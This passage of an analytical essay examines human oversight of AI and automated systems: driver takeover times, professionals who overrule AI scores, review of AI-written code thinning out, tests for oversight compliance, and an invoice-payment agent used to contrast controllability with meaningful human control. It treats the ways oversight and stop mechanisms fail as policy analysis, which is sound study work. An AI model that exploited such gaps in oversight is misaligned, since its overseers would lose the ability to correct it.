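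A test could show that enough drivers can avoid the harm, but it would need many participants. If a share *p* of all drivers can avoid the harm, the chance that *n* randomly chosen drivers all avoid it is *pⁿ*. To be 95 per cent confident that *p* is at least 0.9, a tester needs 0.9ⁿ to fall below 0.05, which takes 29 drivers with no failures. Showing that *p* is at least 0.99 with the same confidence takes 299. Twenty successes out of twenty show only that *p* is at least about 0.86. Many C1 grades therefore probably rest on engineers' judgment rather than on trials of that size.

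### At least ten seconds to take the wheel

The result also depends on what drivers are doing when the fault occurs. Someone already holding the wheel has a much better chance of correcting a sudden pull than someone watching a film. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that keep themselves in lane for long periods without the driver's help. It has been in force since January 2021, and the United Nations treaty register lists 57 parties. The 2023 version allows speeds of up to 130 km/h on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic.

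When the system needs the driver to take back control, it issues a "transition demand". For an unexpected problem, such as missing lane markings or a load falling from a lorry, it must do so as soon as it detects the problem. When it issues the demand, it also switches off any film on the car's own screen. It must escalate the warning within four seconds. If the driver still doesn't take over, the car performs a "minimum risk manoeuvre", turning on its hazard lights and stopping in the safest place it can reach.

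The driver has at least ten seconds after the demand before the car may begin this manoeuvre, unless the system or the vehicle has failed severely. The driver can still take over while the car is braking.

If the end of the route is known in advance, as with a motorway exit, the system has to issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before getting there. At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 metres in ten seconds. The regulation normally limits braking in the manoeuvre to 4 m/s², so stopping takes another 163 metres (36.1² ÷ 8). Unless the car slows down first, the system has to issue the demand at least 524 metres before the exit.

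The car also checks that the driver is available before anything goes wrong. It must have detected at least two separate signs of this, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it gives a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, the car demands that the driver take over. Unbuckling the seat belt also triggers a demand. The Tesla in the 2016 crash couldn't make such checks.

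The regulation allows for drivers who react slowly. If a collision is imminent, the car has to brake or swerve, and if the driver doesn't respond within the ten seconds, the car stops. A stationary car is dangerous on a motorway, but much less so than an uncontrolled one. In June 2026 governments went further and adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules take effect in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026).

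### How long drivers take

In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 520 average takeover times from 129 studies. They measured takeover time from the car's request, or from the event that called for action, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

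The range of takeover times reflects differences between the experiments more than differences between drivers. In a study near the fast end, participants had to brake when they saw a bright red stop sign, and took 0.87 seconds on average. In the slowest study, a display counted down from 60 seconds, and people took about 20 seconds. An earlier review had found the same pattern among ordinary warnings, with drivers taking 1.14 seconds on average when they had three seconds to respond and 3.04 seconds when they had seven. Because people take longer when they have more time, a long takeover time doesn't show that a driver couldn't have responded faster. Zhang and colleagues therefore want researchers to separate drivers' ability to take over from their motivation.

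They analysed the data in three ways, by comparing conditions within each study, by comparing studies with one another and by combining both in a statistical model. In all three, people took over sooner if:

- the situation was urgent;
- they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment;
- the car used sound or vibration, instead of only a visual signal or none.

Holding a phone or other device slowed people down, as did any task that kept their eyes busy. Age had no consistent effect.

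Ten seconds is well above the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, but the average doesn't show how many drivers are much slower, and those drivers are the ones likely to crash. Zhang and colleagues found that means were typically about 1.12 times as high as medians, a sign of a long tail of slow responses. If takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, a common shape for such data, with that ratio and a mean of 2.72 seconds, about one driver in 600 needs more than ten seconds. If a distracting task raises the mean to five seconds, about one in 20 does.

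Nearly all the studies used driving simulators, many of them with only about 20 participants. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, add that participants knew they were in an experiment, and that the analysis measured how quickly people took over, not how well. By that measure, a driver who takes the wheel after one second but swerves into the next lane would still score well.

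Giving every driver more time wouldn't necessarily solve this. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and concluded that results improve as the time allowed rises above what the driver needs, but get worse if it is unnecessarily long. Drivers may take a very early request to take over for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long each driver will need and add a buffer. This is promising, but the car would have to predict well for the slowest drivers, about whom small experiments provide the least data.

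### Professionals who can overrule an AI

A driver in these experiments usually knows that they need to act because the car alerts them, but a loan officer gets no such signal when a score is wrong. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested how professionals act in that situation. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in banking or human resources in Italy and Germany.

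The applicants were real people, drawn from 528 members of the public who had earlier spent five minutes adding up numbers, as a stand-in for work, and played a game in which they could repay borrowed money or keep it. Each professional then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how one of the applicants they chose had performed.

The researchers randomly assigned the professionals to three groups. The first group, of 460 people, chose without help. The second, of 474, saw grades from a "fair" program that ignored gender and nationality. The third, of 477, saw grades from a "generic" program that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told the second and third groups which kind of program they had, and warned the third that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

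The warning made no visible difference, since people followed the generic program as readily as the fair one. They didn't follow either program closely. Even when the program graded one applicant two steps above the other, people chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, and chance would give 50.

This small influence still changed who got the job or the loan. Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair program, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the generic program, they discriminated against women and Italians.

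The Joint Research Centre's own summaries emphasize different parts of the result. EU Policy Lab (2024), from the Centre's policy unit, reported that overseers largely ignored the advice, while EU Policy Lab (2025) reported that they were just as likely to follow it whether or not the program was fair. These findings are compatible because people gave the advice a little weight and didn't adjust that weight for its quality.

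Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a program's advice, rather than automation bias. This is a problem for the AI Act, which mentions automation bias but not the opposite mistake. Some professionals overrode the fair program in favour of the kind of applicant they already preferred, so human oversight brought back discrimination the program had avoided. In interviews afterwards, 13 participants said they put their employer's interests above their own idea of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the program.

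Because participants were assigned to groups at random, the programs very likely caused the differences between the groups. But participants made only 12 choices online, for a few euros and without feedback, which may not resemble a year of work in a bank. Loan officers who saw that the software was right month after month might well come to rely on it much more.

The experiment also measured people's average choices, not whether they caught particular errors. A direct test of automation bias would include deliberately wrong recommendations and a comparison group working without the software, since people also make mistakes on their own. If officers wrongly refused 10 per cent of good applicants without the software and 25 per cent when it wrongly recommended refusal, the measured bias would be 15 percentage points.

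### Review when the work doubles

Records of everyday work avoid the artificiality of an experiment, and software companies keep unusually good ones. A programmer who wants to change a program submits a "pull request", which a colleague normally reviews before the change takes effect. This review is a form of prior approval, and the log records who approved each change and whether they wrote any comments.

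*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses such records from a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer asked staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as written by AI. The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times.

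| Share of pull requests | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| A person only approved it, without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI program reviewed it | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of human-reviewed changes with no written comment rose from about 56 to 69 per cent. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. It looks as if reviewers had a fixed amount of attention for careful review and handled the extra work by clicking "approve".

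The volume of work and the company's decisions seem to explain the decline better than greater trust in AI-written code does. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for size, and found that people were no less likely to review those labelled as AI-written and wrote about 9 per cent more comments on them. Late in the period, the company also began letting some changes through on an AI program's approval alone.

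Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and fixes did not become noticeably more common after AI-written changes. This is evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but He and colleagues point out that these measures miss security holes, outages and code that will be hard to maintain. Reviewers may also approve a change without comment after reading it carefully, so it is impossible to tell from the log how many had stopped paying attention. The study also covered only one company, which had an unlimited budget for AI tools and a public target to meet.

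Evidence from open-source projects is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 code repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with such traces, but the gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it.

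Among people who run fleets of AI agents, the review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024, before such agents were in use, to below 30 per cent. Their work already got less review than everyone else's, so the agents can explain only part of the difference.

A human name in the record may not mean that anyone independently checked the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes research in which the people involved with AI-written pull requests were often steering the agent rather than reviewing its code. Another study it cites covered 278,790 review conversations and found 11.8 per cent more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. So people don't necessarily skimp when they do review AI-written code, and the greater problem seems to be the code that nobody looks at.

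### Checklists and planted errors

Langer, Lazar and Baum's *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes two ways to check whether, for example, a bank complies with the AI Act's oversight requirements. An inspector could use a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer has had training, knows about the tendency to trust AI too much and has a stop button. Or the bank could run an experiment in which overseers work with the system for a set time, while researchers record whether they notice bad outputs, step in when necessary and replace wrong decisions with right ones.

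A checklist is cheap to use, and different inspectors should get similar answers. But the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment would have passed much of it, and the outcome was still discriminatory. They knew what the generic program took into account, saw how each characteristic affected the grade, and could choose either applicant.

An experiment can reveal this kind of failure and compare designs, such as two ways of explaining a score, but it needs people who know how to run such studies. Results from a bank may not apply to a hospital, and may not even hold after a software update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues note that nobody has settled how often to repeat the tests. Small companies would find the tests hardest to afford.

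Tests take longer when errors are rare. Suppose 1 per cent of a scoring system's refusals are wrong, and the bank wants to show with 95 per cent confidence that its officers catch at least nine in ten of them. By the same arithmetic as for the drivers, the officers would have to catch 29 wrong refusals out of 29. They would need to review about 2,900 refusals to encounter that many, which would take 483 hours at ten minutes each. If the testers plant errors in one file out of ten, 290 files and 48 hours are enough, but officers who see a mistake every hour or two will probably be more alert than in their normal work.

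Experiments also need an agreed right answer. Testers can leave out an income figure and see who notices. Planting an "unfair" refusal is much harder, because there are several definitions of fairness and a system can't satisfy all of them at once. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, a company could justify almost any arrangement afterwards as the best available.

They suggest combining the methods, such as by running an experiment when a checklist doesn't give a clear enough result. That would save money, but it could miss the worst cases. A bank with trained officers and a working override button might clearly pass the checklist, and so avoid the experiment, even if its officers have only 72 seconds for each file. It would be better to follow the logic of ISO 26262 and require more evidence when overseers have to prevent more harm. A provider that relies on loan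 officers to catch most wrong refusals should have to show that they do, while a checklist could be enough for a provider whose system only sorts the post. The European draft standard's subclause on testing for automation bias could make this distinction.

Airports have a cheaper way to keep testing people at work. Their X-ray machines occasionally show security staff a picture of a bag containing a fictitious weapon and record whether they spot it. A bank could similarly add a few invented applications to each officer's normal work. It would have to remove them before they affected anyone, and keep them rare enough that officers don't learn to look only for the fakes.

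## Where controllability and meaningful human control come apart

Controllability and meaningful human control do not imply each other. A company can have a working stop function that no person ever uses, or a responsible owner who has no way to interrupt the system. The invoice agent can be set up to have either property without the other.

### Four versions of the invoice agent

In every version, the agent trusts regular suppliers too readily, so if left to itself it would pay one of them for a delivery that never came. Any better outcome has to come from the people and limits around it.

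- Program in charge: a monitoring program halts the agent if it spends more than €500,000 in an hour, and no employee can halt it. The program's maker chose that figure and expected customers to change it. The company assumed that the maker knew best.
- Fourteen-second approvals: one employee approves all 2,000 payments in an eight-hour shift, which leaves 14.4 seconds for each.
- Lost stop command: a competent reviewer with plenty of time spots a false bill and presses stop, but a network fault holds up the command for 90 seconds. At four payments a minute, six more go out.
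- Sealed run: the agent pays bills overnight, and no person or program can interrupt it before morning. The owner's limits are part of its payment code. It can pay only approved suppliers, only for goods the warehouse has recorded, and no more than €50,000 a night. The finance director understands the agent and has agreed in writing to answer for what it pays.

The weapons column below uses elements that recur in that debate: an informed human decision, a chance to intervene in time, limits on the task and an accountable person. Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't normally cover paying suppliers, so the last column describes the same arrangement around a hypothetical high-risk system.

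| Version | Controllable (ISO/IEC) | Tracking | Tracing | Weapons debate | Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program in charge | Yes | Barely | No | No | No |
| Fourteen-second approvals | Yes | No | Perhaps, to a manager | No | Probably not |
| Lost stop command | Yes, but out of control for 90 seconds | Yes, with a lapse | Yes | Depends on the harm | Doubtful without a fallback |
| Sealed run | No | Yes, for one night | Yes | Disputed | Probably not |

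The program in charge and the fourteen-second approvals are controllable but not under meaningful human control. The sealed run is not controllable, but it is under meaningful human control, at least as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven define it. Several of these verdicts are open to argument.

### A program as controller

The program in charge satisfies the ISO/IEC definition, since the company authorised it and it can stop the agent. It tracks one of the company's reasons, avoiding a huge loss, but it would let through any number of false bills for €300. Tracing fails because the maker understands the program but doesn't feel responsible for the threshold, and the company is responsible for the threshold but doesn't understand it.

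The tracing fails because of how the company installed the program. If the finance director had studied the agent, chosen the threshold and accepted responsibility for it, an outcome could be traced to a suitable person even though a program did the stopping. Article 14 would still rule out this arrangement because it requires oversight by natural persons.

### Approving everything

The agent seems controllable under ISO/IEC TS 8200 (2024), even with the fourteen-second approvals. The specification requires the system to show its states usefully to the controller, and the relevant state here is "awaiting approval", which the employee can see at a glance. The agent also carries out every approval and rejection. Nobody can take in an invoice, a contract and a delivery note in 14 seconds, but whether the goods arrived is a fact about the warehouse and not a state of the agent.

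*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), which applies tracking and tracing to AI agents, points out that a system can track near reasons perfectly and still fail to track distant ones. This agent does exactly what the employee clicks, but the company put an employee there to avoid paying for missing goods, and that reason has almost no effect on what the agent pays.

Tracing is harder to judge. The employee isn't in a position to understand what they are approving, but tracing requires only one suitable person, and the manager who set the workload may know that 14 seconds is too short. Suppose the manager has decided that tolerating some fraud costs less than hiring a second employee. The system then responds to the manager's reasons, as the unlawful weapon responded to its commander's, and one could argue that it is under the manager's meaningful control. *Anticipatory Human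 Oversight of Agentic AI* maintains that a system has to track good reasons, which would mean this one is not under meaningful control. That view seems better here, because otherwise a company could bring a system under meaningful human control by caring less about what the system does.

What Article 14 requires depends on what "effectively overseen" means. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a classification of the ways people take part in running AI systems, holds that a person who only rubber-stamps outputs provides no meaningful oversight, even if nothing happens without their approval. Its definition requires overseers to be prepared for the job and able to consciously monitor the system and intervene where necessary, so as to reduce risks substantially. It also distinguishes approvers, who are part of the main decision chain, from overseers, who correct it from outside.

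That distinction is hard to apply to the invoice agent, since rejecting a payment is both a step in the process and a correction of the agent's proposal. But *Constitutive vs. Corrective* usefully concludes from the distinction that well-organised monitoring may protect people better than requiring a person to take part in every decision. The employee would probably catch more false bills by carefully checking only the doubtful payments than by approving all 2,000.

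### Ninety seconds without a stop

While the network is down, the agent is paying a false bill and can't receive a feasible instruction, so it is in an out of control state as TS 8200 defines it. The agent may still be controllable, because the 2022 definition sets no time limit, just as a car is still steerable if it slides on ice for a moment. The quality model ISO/IEC 25059 is stricter, because it measures whether an operator can intervene in time to prevent harm. By that measure, the reviewer was in time if the bank can recall payments for an hour, but too late if the six payments are final.

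The same applies in the debate about weapons, whose harm usually cannot be undone. A missile flying at 250 metres a second covers 22.5 kilometres in 90 seconds.

Tracking also fails temporarily, because the agent carries on when the reviewer has an excellent reason to stop it. But a system with one short fault can still meet a reasonable threshold of reliability. The reviewer isn't to blame for the six payments. Responsibility traces back to whoever accepted a connection with no fallback, if they understood the risk or could have.

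Article 14 doesn't specify how quickly a stop must take effect. Griesel and Matschak read it as letting a person interrupt the system "at any point in time", which would make even a short delay a defect. On a more lenient reading, the words "appropriate and proportionate" would excuse a delay that does no lasting damage.

A provider could avoid the argument by having the agent pause itself whenever it loses contact with the reviewer's computer for five seconds. At most one more payment would go out, and the agent would then be in a suspended state rather than out of control. Trains have long had a similar device, which applies the brakes if the driver lets go of a handle.

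### Nobody awake

The sealed run has no controller, so it isn't controllable. But this depends on where the programmers put the owner's limits, because TS 8200 counts a separate controlling part of a system as an external agent. If the programmers moved the €50,000 limit from the payment code into a separate program that halts the agent, the sealed run would become controllable, even though it would make exactly the same payments.

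*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020), which compares defence and transport, would class the owner's limits as indirect control, or "control-by-design". It distinguishes this from direct control, where a person operates the system or can override it.

Their tracking condition still makes a long sealed run hard to defend. Suppose that at one in the morning the bank discovers that criminals have taken over an approved supplier's account. The owner now has a strong reason to stop payments to that supplier, but the agent can't respond to it. The limits cover only the problems the owner foresaw. That may be responsive enough for one night, with a cap the company can afford to lose, but surely not for a month.

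Participants in the weapons debate would disagree about this case. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven contrast Roorda, who relies on planning before launch, with Peter Asaro, who insists that a person must take a "near-time decision" to start each attack. The sealed run meets Roorda's requirement but not Asaro's. Its limits on targets, duration and scale resemble those the Red Cross wanted, but the Red Cross also wanted people to be able to switch a weapon off.

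European lawmakers have sometimes taken a broad view of oversight. Griesel and Matschak report that the Commission's 2020 white paper treated built-in operating limits as a kind of human oversight. An expert group that advised the Commission described a "human-in-command", who decides when and how to use a system, and suggested that more testing could make up for less supervision. The finance director fits the description of a human-in-command. But Article 14 also lists a way to stop the system, and a provider could easily add one to a program that pays bills. A provider would have a better excuse for leaving it out if the system acted too fast for any person to intervene.

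### What an overseer needs

The definitions so far start from the machine, from moral responsibility or from the law. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the person who does the overseeing. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and conclude that an overseer is effective if and only if they have:

- causal power, meaning that they can make a real difference to the system or its effects;
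- epistemic access, meaning that they know enough about the situation, including what would help;
- self-control, meaning that they can decide on an action and carry it out, which is difficult for someone who is exhausted or too bored to pay attention;
- fitting intentions, meaning that they want to reduce the risk.

On this account, a person who has the first three is also morally responsible for how they deal with the risk. Effectiveness is therefore moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. A stop function gives a person some causal power, and the account identifies what else they need before they can fairly answer for the result. This makes it useful for connecting controllability to meaningful human control.

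The employee with 14 seconds has causal power, since each rejection takes effect, but lacks epistemic access. By this account they aren't morally responsible for the false bills they approve, although the log shows their name beside every one. The reviewer whose command went missing met every condition except causal power. Sterz and colleagues call a broken stop button a "pseudo-option", because it only seems to let the person change something. Nobody oversees the sealed run during the night, but the account can also apply to roles other than overseer, and the owner may have met all four conditions when setting the limits.

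People seem to notice when they lack a real choice. In the study *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who did, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. An overseer who feels less involved may try less hard, though the feeling itself doesn't make them less responsible.

Sterz and colleagues' account differs from tracking and tracing in how it treats bad intentions. Under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, a commander who knowingly launches an unlawful attack still has meaningful control. Under Sterz and colleagues' account, a racist who oversees university admissions and overturns good rankings for people of colour is responsible for the result but isn't an effective overseer. It seems right to keep those judgments separate, and the admissions example shows that a company can have someone to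 blame for harm without having anyone who prevents it.

Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much knowledge or power is sufficient, because this varies with context. That is reasonable for a general theory, but the company can't use it to work out how much time to allow for each payment.

### Which conditions a standard can specify

Sterz and colleagues list 16 factors that help or hinder overseers and mark which of the four conditions each one usually affects. Five are features of the technical design, such as ways to intervene and explanations of the output. These five affect causal power or epistemic access, but not self-control or fitting intentions, which depend on things like training, tiredness, motivation and job design.

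A product standard can therefore cover about half of what an overseer needs. A standard for the organisation that uses the product can cover more, as these invented requirements suggest.

| Condition | What a standard could require | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | A pause takes effect within five seconds | The manager tells the employee never to use it |
| Epistemic access | The screen shows the invoice beside the contract and the delivery record | The employee has no time to read them |
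| Self-control | A break every hour and a limit on the length of shifts | The employee's attention wanders anyway |
| Fitting intentions | No bonus for the number of payments approved | The employee doesn't care, or is helping the fraudster |

The requirement for the screen goes beyond the wording of Article 14. Sterz and colleagues observe that the Act mentions understanding a system's output but not its input. But the employee can't tell that a payment is wrong without seeing what the agent based it on.

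Requirements meant to improve people's intentions can backfire. If the employee has to write a report after every rejection, they may approve doubtful bills to avoid the paperwork. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) concedes that designers may be unable to stop people with bad intentions, but argues that motivating and satisfying work makes good intentions more likely. A standards committee could recommend such work but would struggle to write a test for it.

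### The case for a narrow definition

The ISO/IEC definition leaves out a lot, but its main strength is that an engineer can test it. An inspector can disconnect the invoice agent's network cable, press stop and count the payments that follow, and two inspectors should get the same number. Tracking is much harder to test, and people can disagree about whose reasons matter even when they agree on the facts.

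Researchers are trying to measure meaningful human control. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines measures of what drivers do in partially automated cars with measures of how much control they feel they have. This could help designers, but people can feel more in control than they are. The employee who occasionally rejects a payment, for example, may feel fully in charge.

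The definition of controllability also lets others decide who should be in control. A factory may want the worker beside a robot to be able to stop it, while a bank may want to limit that power to its security team. Lawmakers can require human oversight where they think it is needed, as they did in Article 14 of the EU AI Act, without changing the definition for every other machine.

Requiring a human controller would also exclude some of the best safeguards. Suppose the agent makes 400 payments a minute and starts paying the same bill repeatedly. An employee who needs one minute to notice and press stop would let through 400 payments, while a program that reacts in 0.3 seconds would let through two. It would be wrong to call the agent uncontrollable because its fastest safeguard is automatic. Safety engineers already plan for such programs. *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and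 AI Systems* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), an unchanged edition of an ISO/IEC report, lists in its contents a supervision function that keeps a system within safe limits.

### The case against

The objection is that a company could get its system certified as controllable when no one is in a position to answer for it. A system with a program in charge would pass, and so would one where an employee approves each bill in fourteen seconds. A supplier who lost money could reasonably conclude from the certificate that somebody had been in charge, when in fact the program had applied a threshold that nobody chose for this company, or the employee had no time to read the bill.

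The supplier has arguably misread the definition, which doesn't say that anyone is responsible. But "controllable" is an ordinary word, and few buyers will look up clause 3.5.6 of a vocabulary standard. European law doesn't give them a clear alternative. *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence and Technical Standardisation* (2024, in French) criticises the AI Act for never expressly defining human oversight and for scattering its components over several articles. Companies will probably put their effort into controllability, which has a definition that a laboratory can test, rather than into human oversight, which has no such definition.

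Sterz and colleagues also see a legal danger. Even if a provider follows a harmonised standard, a court may still have to decide whether people could oversee the system effectively. If a committee settles for what is easy to measure, its standard might fail in court after companies have spent years building products around it.

These arguments are stronger against relying on the definition alone than against the definition itself. Adding responsibility to the definition would make it harder to test, because an engineer examining a stop function can't tell whether the finance director understands the agent. It would be better to require every claim of controllability to specify the controller, how long a stop takes and what harm the stop is meant to prevent. The program in charge could still be certified, but the certificate would list a program as the controller, so a buyer would know to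 ask which person had chosen its limits.
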